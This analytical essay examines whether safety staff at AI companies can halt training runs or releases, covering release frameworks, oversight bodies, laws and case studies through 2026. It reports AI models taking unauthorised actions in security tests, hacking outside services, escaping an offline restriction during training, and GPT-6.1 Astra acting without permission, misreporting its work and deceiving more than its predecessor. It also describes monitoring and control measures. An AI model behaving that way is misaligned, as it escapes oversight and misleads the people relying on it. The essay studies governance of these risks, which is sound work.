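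The push came before Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from the end of August. By then the company was dealing with several incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. It responded by requiring outside testers to isolate its models more strictly when testing them with reduced safeguards. It also cut back access to the systems that hold its models and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, eSecurity Planet reported. The incidents seem to have led to these new controls within weeks, but they don't explain the move of the 150 engineers, which happened earlier.

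According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was also hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026 to prevent the misuse of its models for things like nuclear weapons, cybercrime and fraud. But vacancies are promises too, and a company may take months to fill them or never do so.

Anthropic also directs staff towards safety through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It expects many of the goals to need large efforts across departments. Such goals let safety staff ask another department for help without relying on personal favours, though a department with its own deadlines may still refuse. Outsiders can also, in principle, check whether the company has met the goals.

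OpenAI gave safety more compute in 2026 by adding monitoring. eWeek reported an extra 20% for monitoring during development, the same percentage as in the Superalignment promise, but this amount grows with the runs a company monitors. In the third year of the earlier example, a company that monitored all 900 units of its work would use another 180 for monitoring, compared with the 5 units a year that the even reading of the promise would give to research. Safety researchers can't use this compute for their own experiments, however. Monitoring may catch a model that misbehaves, but researchers still have to work out how to train models to behave well.

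No leading AI company seems to publish the share of its compute that currently goes to safety. Companies have some reason to keep their total compute secret from rivals, but a percentage would reveal little about the total. Deciding what to count as safety is harder. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and a company that wanted a high figure could include all of it. A useful disclosure would give separate shares of current compute for research on future risks, tests of new models, monitoring and product safeguards. Until companies publish something like this, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share is rising or falling.

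### Promises, sponsors and incidents

OpenAI's promise helped it recruit. Leike was trying to hire machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and a large supply of chips was part of the attraction. The promise also gave journalists and senators a specific figure to ask about. But OpenAI got the publicity and the recruits immediately, while setting aside the compute would have become harder as its products grew and needed the same chips. The people who had joined because of the promise had no way to enforce it except by resigning.

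Sponsors can quickly get resources that no rule requires. The evidence that the Superalignment team depended on a sponsor comes from anonymous people describing a single unusual year, so it supports only weak conclusions about other companies. It is still consistent with what the former employee said about Mądry and with what Shah says about relying on Anca Dragan. A team would be safer with several sponsors whose positions don't depend on one another. If each of three sponsors had an independent 30% chance of leaving or losing influence in a given year, the chance of losing all three would be under 3%.

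Incidents seem to bring resources faster than promises or sponsors do, because people who had opposed spending on a danger can then see what it looks like. Companies then spend mostly on preventing a repeat. After a model breaks out of a test environment, staff can easily get approval for stronger isolation, but have a much harder time getting it for research on a danger that hasn't yet appeared. This is a serious limitation if the worst harms come without a smaller incident first.

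The Superalignment team never had the protected budget that supporters of formal authority want, so this evidence doesn't show whether one would work. Even a small budget could be valuable if it grew with the company. In the example, reserving 2% of each year's compute would give the safety team 80 units over four years, four times the 20 units it would get from a promise of 20% of the compute secured to date.

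## Who can stop a release under the written rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. The rules are more specific than OpenAI's promise of compute, and they apply before every major launch. But they cover what the company will do in much more detail than which employee can make the company do it.

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. Companies revise them often, so the table gives the edition used for each row. Anthropic has since replaced the edition shown.

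| Company and edition | Who assesses risk | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What staff can do if overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and state conditions) | Research and safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Report a breach of the rules; ask for a summary of the tests and the group's advice |
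| Anthropic (version 2, 2024) | Technical teams | The same teams, in written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers | Report a breach anonymously to the officer, or to directors if it concerns the officer |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Safety and model teams | Safety teams | An internal governance body | Google's chief executive | Go to a more senior manager |
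| Meta (2025) | Experts from several departments | The same experts | Senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes | Use the internal channel that Californian law requires |
| xAI (2025) | Staff responsible for each danger | The same staff | Executives | Elon Musk | Use the same legal channel, or warn the government of an imminent threat |

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches one of the framework's dangerous capability levels, the company can release it only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate. Rohin Shah's account of his advisory role suggests that Google's chief executive would make the final decision in a dispute.

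Meta promised in its Frontier AI Framework not to release a model that it rates as a "high" risk, and to stop developing one that it rates "critical". But Meta's leaders make the final judgement about the rating, so a safety researcher who thinks they have rated a model too low can't use the promise to stop its release.

### OpenAI's advisory group

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work by outside testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger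 safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a person he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to “filibuster”". The leadership appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

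The group can decide some matters itself. It approves the company's threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. That second power could be important because a covered model needs a Capabilities Report and a recorded decision from the group, even if the leadership then ignores the group's advice.

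OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, chaired the group. OpenAI describes the members as leaders from across the company, so outsiders can't tell how many are safety staff and how many have products to launch.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which the company promises to track and investigate. But the rules allow the chief executive to release a model against the group's advice, so an employee who thinks that decision was terrible has no breach to report.

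Under the framework's strictest rule, OpenAI must halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified such safeguards when it published the rule in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. OpenAI writes the standard, so it can also end the halt by writing one.

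The rule, or the concern behind it, slowed OpenAI down when Astra approached this level in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security requirements for work on Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership had the final decision, subject to the board, on whether these requirements were strict enough.

Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI could still respond to a competitor's release by lowering the written standard that a safety employee relies on.

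### The board committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, days after it closed the Superalignment team. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Sam Altman would lead the committee with three other directors and that it would make recommendations to the full board. Altman would therefore have helped supervise his own decisions. Obsolete reported that by September he had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, had become its chair.

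The 2025 framework gave the committee the right to review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, but the power to reverse a decision belonged to the full board.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, secured more for the committee. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions:

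- The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The SSC remains a committee of the foundation. It can require further safeguards, and can go as far as halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
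- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, though he can observe its board meetings.

The most valuable of these powers for safety staff is the committee's power to halt a release that is within the thresholds. An employee who reports a breach has to show that somebody broke a rule, but the committee can stop a release because it thinks the rule is too weak, even if the leadership was entitled to approve it.

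The committee consists of directors, and safety staff don't control it and can't make it meet. It learns about a model largely from the executives whose decision it may have to reverse. The committee can block a release outright, but this helps staff only if they can get their concerns to it before the launch.

### Stopping a training run

OpenAI's rules on training give its staff more direct power than its rules on releases do. Under the system OpenAI described in August 2026, software monitors a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

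Here, a team that can't decide in time should pause the work, and staff don't have to persuade an executive that the danger is real. This is the closest any of these rules comes to letting junior safety employees stop work. But the power is narrow because it depends on a specific kind of alert. OpenAI also doesn't say in the post what happens if the research team thinks an alert is false and the safety team disagrees, or who can restart the work.

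OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, cover the decision whether to run training. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends keeping records of its agents' actions that nobody can edit later. It also recommends setting limits in advance on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and blocking further progress if a result exceeds the limit.

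According to thezvi, the guidelines provide for recorded dissents, along with audits, escalation and approval by senior leaders. A dissent doesn't stop anything, but it could help an overruled staff member, because the board or an investigator could later see that she objected before the run and why.

If all three senior approvals are necessary, the Head of Safety can block a run by refusing to sign. Suppose the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist each independently refuse half of all dangerous runs and a tenth of safe ones. They would stop 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of the dangerous runs and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the safe ones. If they all rely on the same briefing and have the same incentives, they will mostly refuse the same runs, and the share of dangerous runs stopped will fall towards the 50% that one of them would stop alone. That is a good reason to include the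 board and ordinary technical staff, as thezvi suggests, though each further approver would also block more safe runs.

The Head of Safety may not yet have a secure veto. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines, so an executive who overrode a refusal to approve a release might not be breaking a binding rule.

### A review that "may" happen

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations about risk "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI still requires a safety review between stages, but the SAG might not take part in it.

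The 2025 framework was stricter because it required staff to submit a Capabilities Report to the group for every covered model. OpenAI may not have meant to weaken this requirement. A company that updates its models constantly has good reason not to send the group routine cases, and "may" could be loose wording, since the post is a public overview. If "may" is the actual rule, someone outside the group chooses which cases it sees.

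A rough calculation shows what that choice could cost. Suppose the group spots 80% of dangerous releases and nobody else spots any. The leadership follows its advice 70% of the time, and the board reverses a quarter of the decisions to ignore it. The share of dangerous releases that OpenAI stops is then

0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.62.

If the leadership leaves the group out of a fifth of these cases at random, the share falls from 62% to about 50%. The board is also worse off in the cases the group doesn't see, because it has no objection from the group to look into.

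### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, from October 2024, technical teams wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the officer together decided whether the model could go ahead. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, before a release.

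The chief executive needs the officer's agreement to make a joint decision, so the officer has much more than advisory power. The policy also made him responsible for making sure safety work had enough resources and for telling the board about serious breaches. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan had the standing to refuse Dario Amodei, which a newly hired risk manager might lack. But he also shared responsibility for the research he might have to stop, as Mia Glaese does at OpenAI.

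Staff could anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer, or to members of the board if the complaint concerned the officer himself. Anthropic promised to investigate these reports and protect the people who made them. The wider channels it added in February 2026 make it easier to ask whether something is a breach. But like OpenAI's process, Anthropic's helps less when a decision is unwise but within the rules.

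Anthropic's board also had to approve changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer proposed. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's first rules, noted this commitment and another to share test results with the board. It also welcomed OpenAI's decision to let its board overrule the leadership, because AI companies rarely gave their boards any specific power beyond removing the chief executive.

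Anthropic later promised to check a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses to shape Claude's behaviour. The aim is to find serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The conflicts must be ones that Claude itself can detect, and Anthropic will describe the process in its public Risk Reports. This extends oversight to everyday training choices that a veto over releases would miss, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block a release.

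### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies more on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and on regular Risk Reports assessing the dangers of its models and its protections against them. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

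Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that some protections it had once planned to require would be very hard for one company to achieve without government help. Tests had also been less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.

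These are serious reasons, and a pledge does little good if the company expects to break it. If Anthropic's leaders had decided they would not stop while rivals kept advancing, saying so in February was more honest than leaving staff to rely on a promise the company would break when it was most needed.

But a pledge to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. A company that is far ahead can stop for three months and still be ahead, so it gives up little by promising to. If the promise applies only to a company with a clear lead, two evenly matched companies like those in the earlier example could both keep it and still race each other. The newsletter Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

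Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger might grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Regular Risk Reports may describe a danger more accurately than a yes-or-no threshold, but a safety employee can more easily insist on a halt when a threshold has been crossed than when a report has become somewhat more worrying.

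The change probably weakened Anthropic's safety staff, even if it didn't change their jobs or reporting lines. Under the old pledge, an employee could argue that the safeguards were inadequate, so the company had to stop. Now she may also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors, and executives usually know more about the market than she does.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

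The code requires signatories to make a board committee or similar body responsible for overseeing severe risks, and executives responsible for managing them. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor that work, and must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Somebody who runs both research and safety, as Glaese does, would therefore be unsuitable for that role. The company must also have internal or external auditors check the system. This structure is close to the three lines of defense that Jonas Schuett recommended.

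Signatories must give these people suitable staff, money, information and compute. The code sets no percentage, but a safety lead can tell executives that too little compute may put the company in breach, an argument the Superalignment team didn't have. The code also asks companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to make risk assessors independent enough to be unbiased. But staff with these resources and the freedom to object still can't refuse a release.

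In the public summary of its European framework, OpenAI gives oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. They can take responsibility for what the company offers in Europe, but their influence over a training run in the United States is much less clear.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe their internal governance, but the law doesn't require them to put a safety officer in charge or give anyone a veto. They must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, and share those employees' reports with officers and directors every quarter. A launch can easily happen between two quarterly updates, so the channel suits persistent problems better than urgent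 objections.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost $50 million, so a single fine would be at most 2% of what the company saved by going ahead. Bad publicity and later lawsuits might cost it far more.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. This can help safety staff a great deal if the company chooses to give them real power in its framework. If the framework requires the Head of Safety to approve every release, releasing a model without her approval would be a violation, and the state could seek a penalty. If it says only that executives must consider her advice, they can consider it, reject it and still comply. The law may even lead cautious company lawyers to oppose giving her more power, since the company could be fined for breaking any commitment it adds.

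OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the legal document, but it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release. OpenAI uses the *Preparedness Framework* partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires, so a court might have to settle whether breaking a rule that appears only in that document would violate SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safety staff could have cited that legal standard regardless of what their company's framework said, but the final law left it out. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor with good access could find out whether a company skipped a review or ignored its own threshold. But if the framework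 lets executives overrule their advisers, an audit could find that they complied with the framework when they did so.

The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's safeguards, thezvi reported. Safety staff can supply evidence for such cases, but they don't decide whether to bring them.

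### Who holds a veto, and who can take it away

None of the five companies' rules gives a member of the safety staff a secure veto over releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer came closest under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the chief executive had to decide jointly with him, but the officer, Kaplan, was a co-founder with a large research job. OpenAI's Head of Safety may be able to block a training run, and its on-call teams can pause one after an alert. Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) clearly has the power to halt the release of a finished model, and its members are directors rather than safety staff.

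People who can change a rule can usually remove the power it gives. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, but the leadership decides, as it does on releases. The leadership can therefore reduce the SAG's role without the group's agreement.

The group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and several executives can propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company's legal department runs the process. The SSC and the Irish directors see important changes "for oversight", but their approval is not required. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Safety staff can argue against a change while the company is considering it, but the public may learn of it only after it takes effect.

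Anthropic requires board approval for policy changes, which makes it harder for a chief executive to drop a safeguard shortly before a launch. But the requirement did not preserve the company's pledge to pause, and a board that shares the chief executive's view of the competition has little reason to object.

The SSC's power to halt releases is harder for OpenAI to remove, because the company accepted it as a condition of its restructuring and must notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance. The Head of Safety's signature and the SAG's reviews have no comparable outside protection.

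## When safety staff stopped a release and when they failed

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, set up a Deployment Safety Board to review models before either company released them. The board relied on someone sending it each model. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on some users in India without the board's review. Some of the answers came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo described this to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the newspaper published his account.

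No public account names anyone who objected beforehand, probably because the people who would have objected didn't know about the test. OpenAI's directors learned of it only afterwards. Microsoft decided to run the test, and a short wait for a review would probably have done it little harm, since this was a small trial in one country. Microsoft released the new Bing more widely in February 2023, and within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. The Deployment Safety Board might not have predicted that, but it had no chance to review the test beforehand.

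### GPT-4 Turbo

Some reports merge the Indian test with a 2023 dispute about a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. In that dispute, the DSB did get its review, because an executive insisted on it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, said in a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that Jason Kwon headed the legal department at the time and that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Kwon, found that his account didn't match Altman's, and sent the model for review anyway. OpenAI launched the model that November at its first developer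 conference, so a slow review might have left the company without its main announcement.

Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines, and may benefit if people distrust Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That makes it less likely that she invented the story out of hostility. She knew what Kwon had told her but could only infer what Altman believed, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers.

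The dispute was over whether to check GPT-4 Turbo for faults, as nobody had found one. Murati won partly because she was senior enough to question the chief executive's word and go straight to the head of the legal department. A safety researcher who heard that the lawyers had approved an exemption might well have believed it. OpenAI could easily have removed most of this weakness by requiring its lawyers to send any exemption to the DSB themselves, in writing.

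### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had chosen the launch date and that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, which they finished in about a week. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

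The staff who complained objected to the schedule. They had no test result showing that GPT-4o was dangerous. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the tests had been sufficient, but that the team would not want to work that way again. The Wall Street Journal later reported that further analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its safety report, published that August, OpenAI rated the model a "medium" risk for persuasion, which the rules permitted. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, OpenAI was still assessing the model's risk after millions of people could use it.

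Passing a short test is weaker evidence of safety than passing a long one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and each week of testing has a 40% chance of finding the fault if it exists. If testers find nothing after one week, the chance of a fault is still about 3%. If they find nothing after four weeks, it is about 0.7%. An executive who hears only that the model passed would find both results equally reassuring.

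If OpenAI had waited another three weeks, Google could have held its conference without competition from GPT-4o. That would have been a real loss for OpenAI, though mostly of publicity. If safety staff and leadership had agreed on a minimum testing time before anyone chose a release date, the staff could have asked for a delay without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

### The update that felt slightly off

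An OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI describes such testers as experienced model designers, so they may not have been safety staff. They were relying on their impressions from using the model, while the automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

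The good trial result didn't count against the testers' suspicion, because a model that tells people what they want to hear should do well in a trial that measures whether people like it. The company could have spent a few days checking what the testers had noticed, and delaying a routine update would have done little harm.

The company could also risk being wrong, because it can replace a chatbot on its own servers within days. This is a reasonable argument for releasing quickly when the worst likely outcome is annoying, but not when a model might act on other people's computers or help someone make a weapon, because withdrawing it doesn't undo the damage. Even flattery can do lasting harm if a user acts on bad advice during those three days.

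OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well. That gave testers' impressions more weight. The promise hasn't had a clear public test, because the problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra showed up in measurements.

### Pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 changed more decisions at OpenAI than any publicly known warning from its safety staff. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which the company didn't name.

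OpenAI announced two slowdowns in August, for overlapping reasons. The first, on 7 August, concerned the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had taken no part in the attack and that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plans. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually, and the company never presented the slowdown as a decision against releasing it.

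The second announcement, on 18 August, covered the two-week training pause. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It wanted more evidence from smaller runs about how its models behaved before going ahead with its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the move to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs involving Astra or cyberattacks also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard.

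These pauses were more disruptive than the earlier ones, but OpenAI limited the disruption by continuing its other research and selling its existing products. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the training pause.

OpenAI hasn't said who proposed the pauses or whether anyone opposed them. Safety staff must have done much of the work, since somebody had to assess Astra and decide what was wrong with the research environments. They may have asked for the same controls before July and failed to persuade executives until the attack. But they may equally have overlooked the danger until then.

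The attack also gave safety staff a way to measure a problem that had been hard to quantify. OpenAI used it to build a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This result made Astra much easier to release, and a bad one would have greatly helped safety staff stop the release.

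Still, a company can do very well on a test modelled on its last disaster and remain exposed to a different one. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. This doesn't contradict the 0% result, because the two tests measured different things under different conditions, but the 0% doesn't show that Astra always respects limits.

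OpenAI released Astra with extra monitoring instead of delaying it further. The company checks for misbehaviour whenever customers use the model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Safety staff may count this as a success because the company accepted a continuing expense to reduce a risk, though they also helped make the release possible.

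### The pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported.

That looks slow compared with the 30-minute limit for checking alerts that OpenAI had described the month before. The alert may not have been serious enough for the limit to apply, or the limit may not yet have covered this run. If it did apply, the staff with the clearest power to stop work at OpenAI took about five times as long as it allowed.

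OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the pause as brief and reports that by mid-November OpenAI had resumed training the models after cutting off their internet access. Safety staff would have found it much harder to get that access removed before an agent had misused it, because research agents are more useful when they can look things up.

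### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September it announced that it would not do so. The Associated Press (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

The researchers' evidence came from internal tests, in which the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

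Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. She described a trade-off with "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

To see the trade-off, suppose a user asks a model to collect figures from a company database and the password doesn't work. A lazy model would report failure at once. A persistent one might look for the same figures in a public report, which the user would probably like, or try a colleague's password, which the user hasn't authorised. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both unless the grader can tell them apart. If the model doesn't mention that it used the colleague's password, the user can't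 correct it either.

It isn't clear how far Jain and her colleagues made the decision themselves. OpenAI's framework leaves such decisions to the company's leadership. Jain explained the decision in public, but companies often ask a technical expert to explain executives' decisions. Nobody has described a meeting at which an executive wanted to release the model and safety staff refused. At most, the public evidence shows that safety staff found the faults, judged them too serious for a release, and got the result they wanted.

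### Whether the hold proves much

There is a good case that safety staff can stop a release at OpenAI. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship, despite a planned launch. It announced the hold the day before its developer conference, when it would have liked to show off its best work. No regulator had ordered it to wait, and OpenAI didn't attribute the decision to any capability threshold in its framework. The model's faults concerned honesty and permission, and Jain's wording suggests that it failed narrowly. An executive who wanted an excuse to release it could have pointed to the improvement in laziness and promised to fix the rest later.

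The timing supports a less flattering explanation, because even an executive who cared only about the share sale might have held the model back that week. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training only days before. Its agents had recently caused a series of embarrassing incidents, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 cases of posting users' images to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. If OpenAI had knowingly released a more deceptive model then, and it had caused a similar incident, the company would have struggled to defend itself.

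OpenAI also had several other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the hold (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). At the developer conference, it upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI's index of its safety reports, *Deployment safety*, also lists a GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to Sol and Luna.

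A delay can cost a company much less if it already has a substitute to sell. If a company's best model earns $1 billion a month and a successor would earn 10% more, holding back the successor for a month costs $100 million. Holding back the original for a month would have cost the full $1 billion if the company had nothing else to sell. If a harm from either model would cost the company $2 billion, it should delay the successor when the chance of harm is above 5%, but the original only when the chance is above 50%. A tester who puts the chance at 20% would therefore stop the successor but, with the same evidence, fail to stop the original.

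The release of GPT-6.1 Sol makes the publicity explanation less convincing. If OpenAI had only wanted to look cautious, it could have held back both models, at least until the White House meeting was over. Instead it held back only the one that had done badly in its tests. This suggests that the test results affected the decision, though it isn't conclusive, because Sol is a cheaper model and may have seemed less dangerous anyway.

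The two explanations are also compatible. Public attention can make an executive afraid to release a deceptive model, but somebody has to discover the deception first. OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October despite the attention if it hadn't run the tests, and it might have released the model with a warning if there had been no attention. I would be more confident that safety staff can stop a flagship model if OpenAI had stopped this release in a quiet month, with no other new model to offer.

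### What happened to the model afterwards

OpenAI planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later members of the GPT-6 family, investigate what had caused the faults, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, Engadget reported. A base model is the result of pretraining, before developers shape its behaviour. OpenAI could therefore keep the pretraining it had already paid for and redo some of the later work, which made the hold cheaper than cancelling a whole generation of models. Reusing the base model was also sensible, since nothing in the public account suggests that it was at fault.

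The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 had been due in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for the next Astra. During that time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and by the launch Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg.

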